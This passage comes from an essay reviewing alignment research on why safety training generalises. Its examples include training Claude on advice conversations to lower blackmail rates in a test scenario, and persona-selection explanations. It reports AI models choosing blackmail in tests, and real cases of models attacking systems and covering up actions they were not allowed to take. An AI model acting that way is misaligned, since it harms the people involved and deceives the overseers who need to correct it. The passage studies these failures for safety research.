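In the advice data, a user has a dilemma and the model only talks it through, whereas in the test the model itself acts. Training on these conversations still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data made to resemble the test. It also generalised better. Training on near-copies of the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit covering many other situations, while the model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score in an older version of that audit.

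The two datasets differ in more than the type of situation, though. Claude rewrote every response in the advice data, but not those in the near-copies, to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the model trained on advice chose the harmful option 19 percent of the time, hardly better than with no added training. The benefit came mostly from the content of the responses, and the unfamiliar setting did little by itself.

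In other experiments, the researchers trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, before any training on chats. Training on a large set of these texts, with an emphasis on the stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

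Kutasov and colleagues explain the original failure in terms close to persona selection. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They argue that when the model was placed in an office conflict and could send emails, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AIs in stories. In one of their tests, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that context determines which character the model simulates, and that safety training had mostly improved one of them.

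Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other models attacked real systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. In *Alignment and distrust*, Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment.

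The two Anthropic papers disagree less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training data generalised poorly. They succeeded with a few carefully made datasets, mostly on two older and smaller models, and they warn that these methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. Lindsey's statement covers a company's experience with many attempts on newer models. As a general judgement rather than a controlled experiment, it can't show that the advice data would fail today, but it is a good reason not to treat the success with that data as typical.

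Training against a specific failure can also have broader effects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise short training runs against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for and in multi-turn audits. But a new deception test resembles training against deception much more than a blackmail scenario resembles giving advice.

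### Is broad generalisation a sign of selection?

Persona selection offers an explanation of why reasons matter. Suppose a scrupulous character and one who merely avoids trouble would each decline to blackmail someone 95 percent of the time. The harmless choice is then no evidence of which character is acting. But if the scrupulous character would explain the choice in ethical terms 50 percent of the time and the other only 10 percent, each such explanation multiplies the odds that the scrupulous character is acting by 5, and four of them multiply the odds by 625. The scrupulous character also behaves well in situations that the training never mentioned.

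The small amount of data supports this reading. Three million tokens is very little from which to learn ethics, and the model surely had most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining. A broad change after so little training is therefore some evidence that the training drew on a broad trait the model already had. The same reasoning applied to the quick recovery of dangerous knowledge.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because training could also have taught a new procedure that happens to apply widely. After the advice training, Claude's responses in the blackmail test listed the available options and checked each against ethical principles before choosing one. Before the training, responses that ended in blackmail often treated the goal as reason enough for it. Once a model has written that blackmail would be a betrayal, it is unlikely to commit it, much as a response that opens with a refusal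 rarely turns into compliance. The improvement might come from this habit of writing out the options, with no change in character.

Narrow generalisation is just as ambiguous. Training on near-copies might have built a detector for that kind of scenario, or it might have selected a better character only in such scenarios, since a character's probability depends on the context.

Nadaf's method could help separate the explanations. Researchers could repeat the advice training while removing the directions that distinguish existing characters, then test the model in the distant situations. If the model still learned to give good advice but no longer behaved better in those situations, the broad effect would depend on the old directions. If the broad effect survived, training must have found or built another route. The test couldn't separate the explanations if removing the directions also stopped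 the model from learning to give advice, as happened with the narrow behaviour in Nadaf's experiment.

Developers can also change which characters are available to select. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares post-training to sculpting a block of marble that pretraining provides. But Kutasov and colleagues treated the constitution as new knowledge for the base model to learn, and Marks and colleagues describe it as an attempt to create a new archetype of how an AI can behave. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data made the finished assistant correspondingly better or worse. In such cases developers first build a character, or at least add detail to one, by training on documents, and then select it by training on chats. Researchers who compared the model only before and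 after the chat training would find selection, and would miss that the document training had built part of the character.
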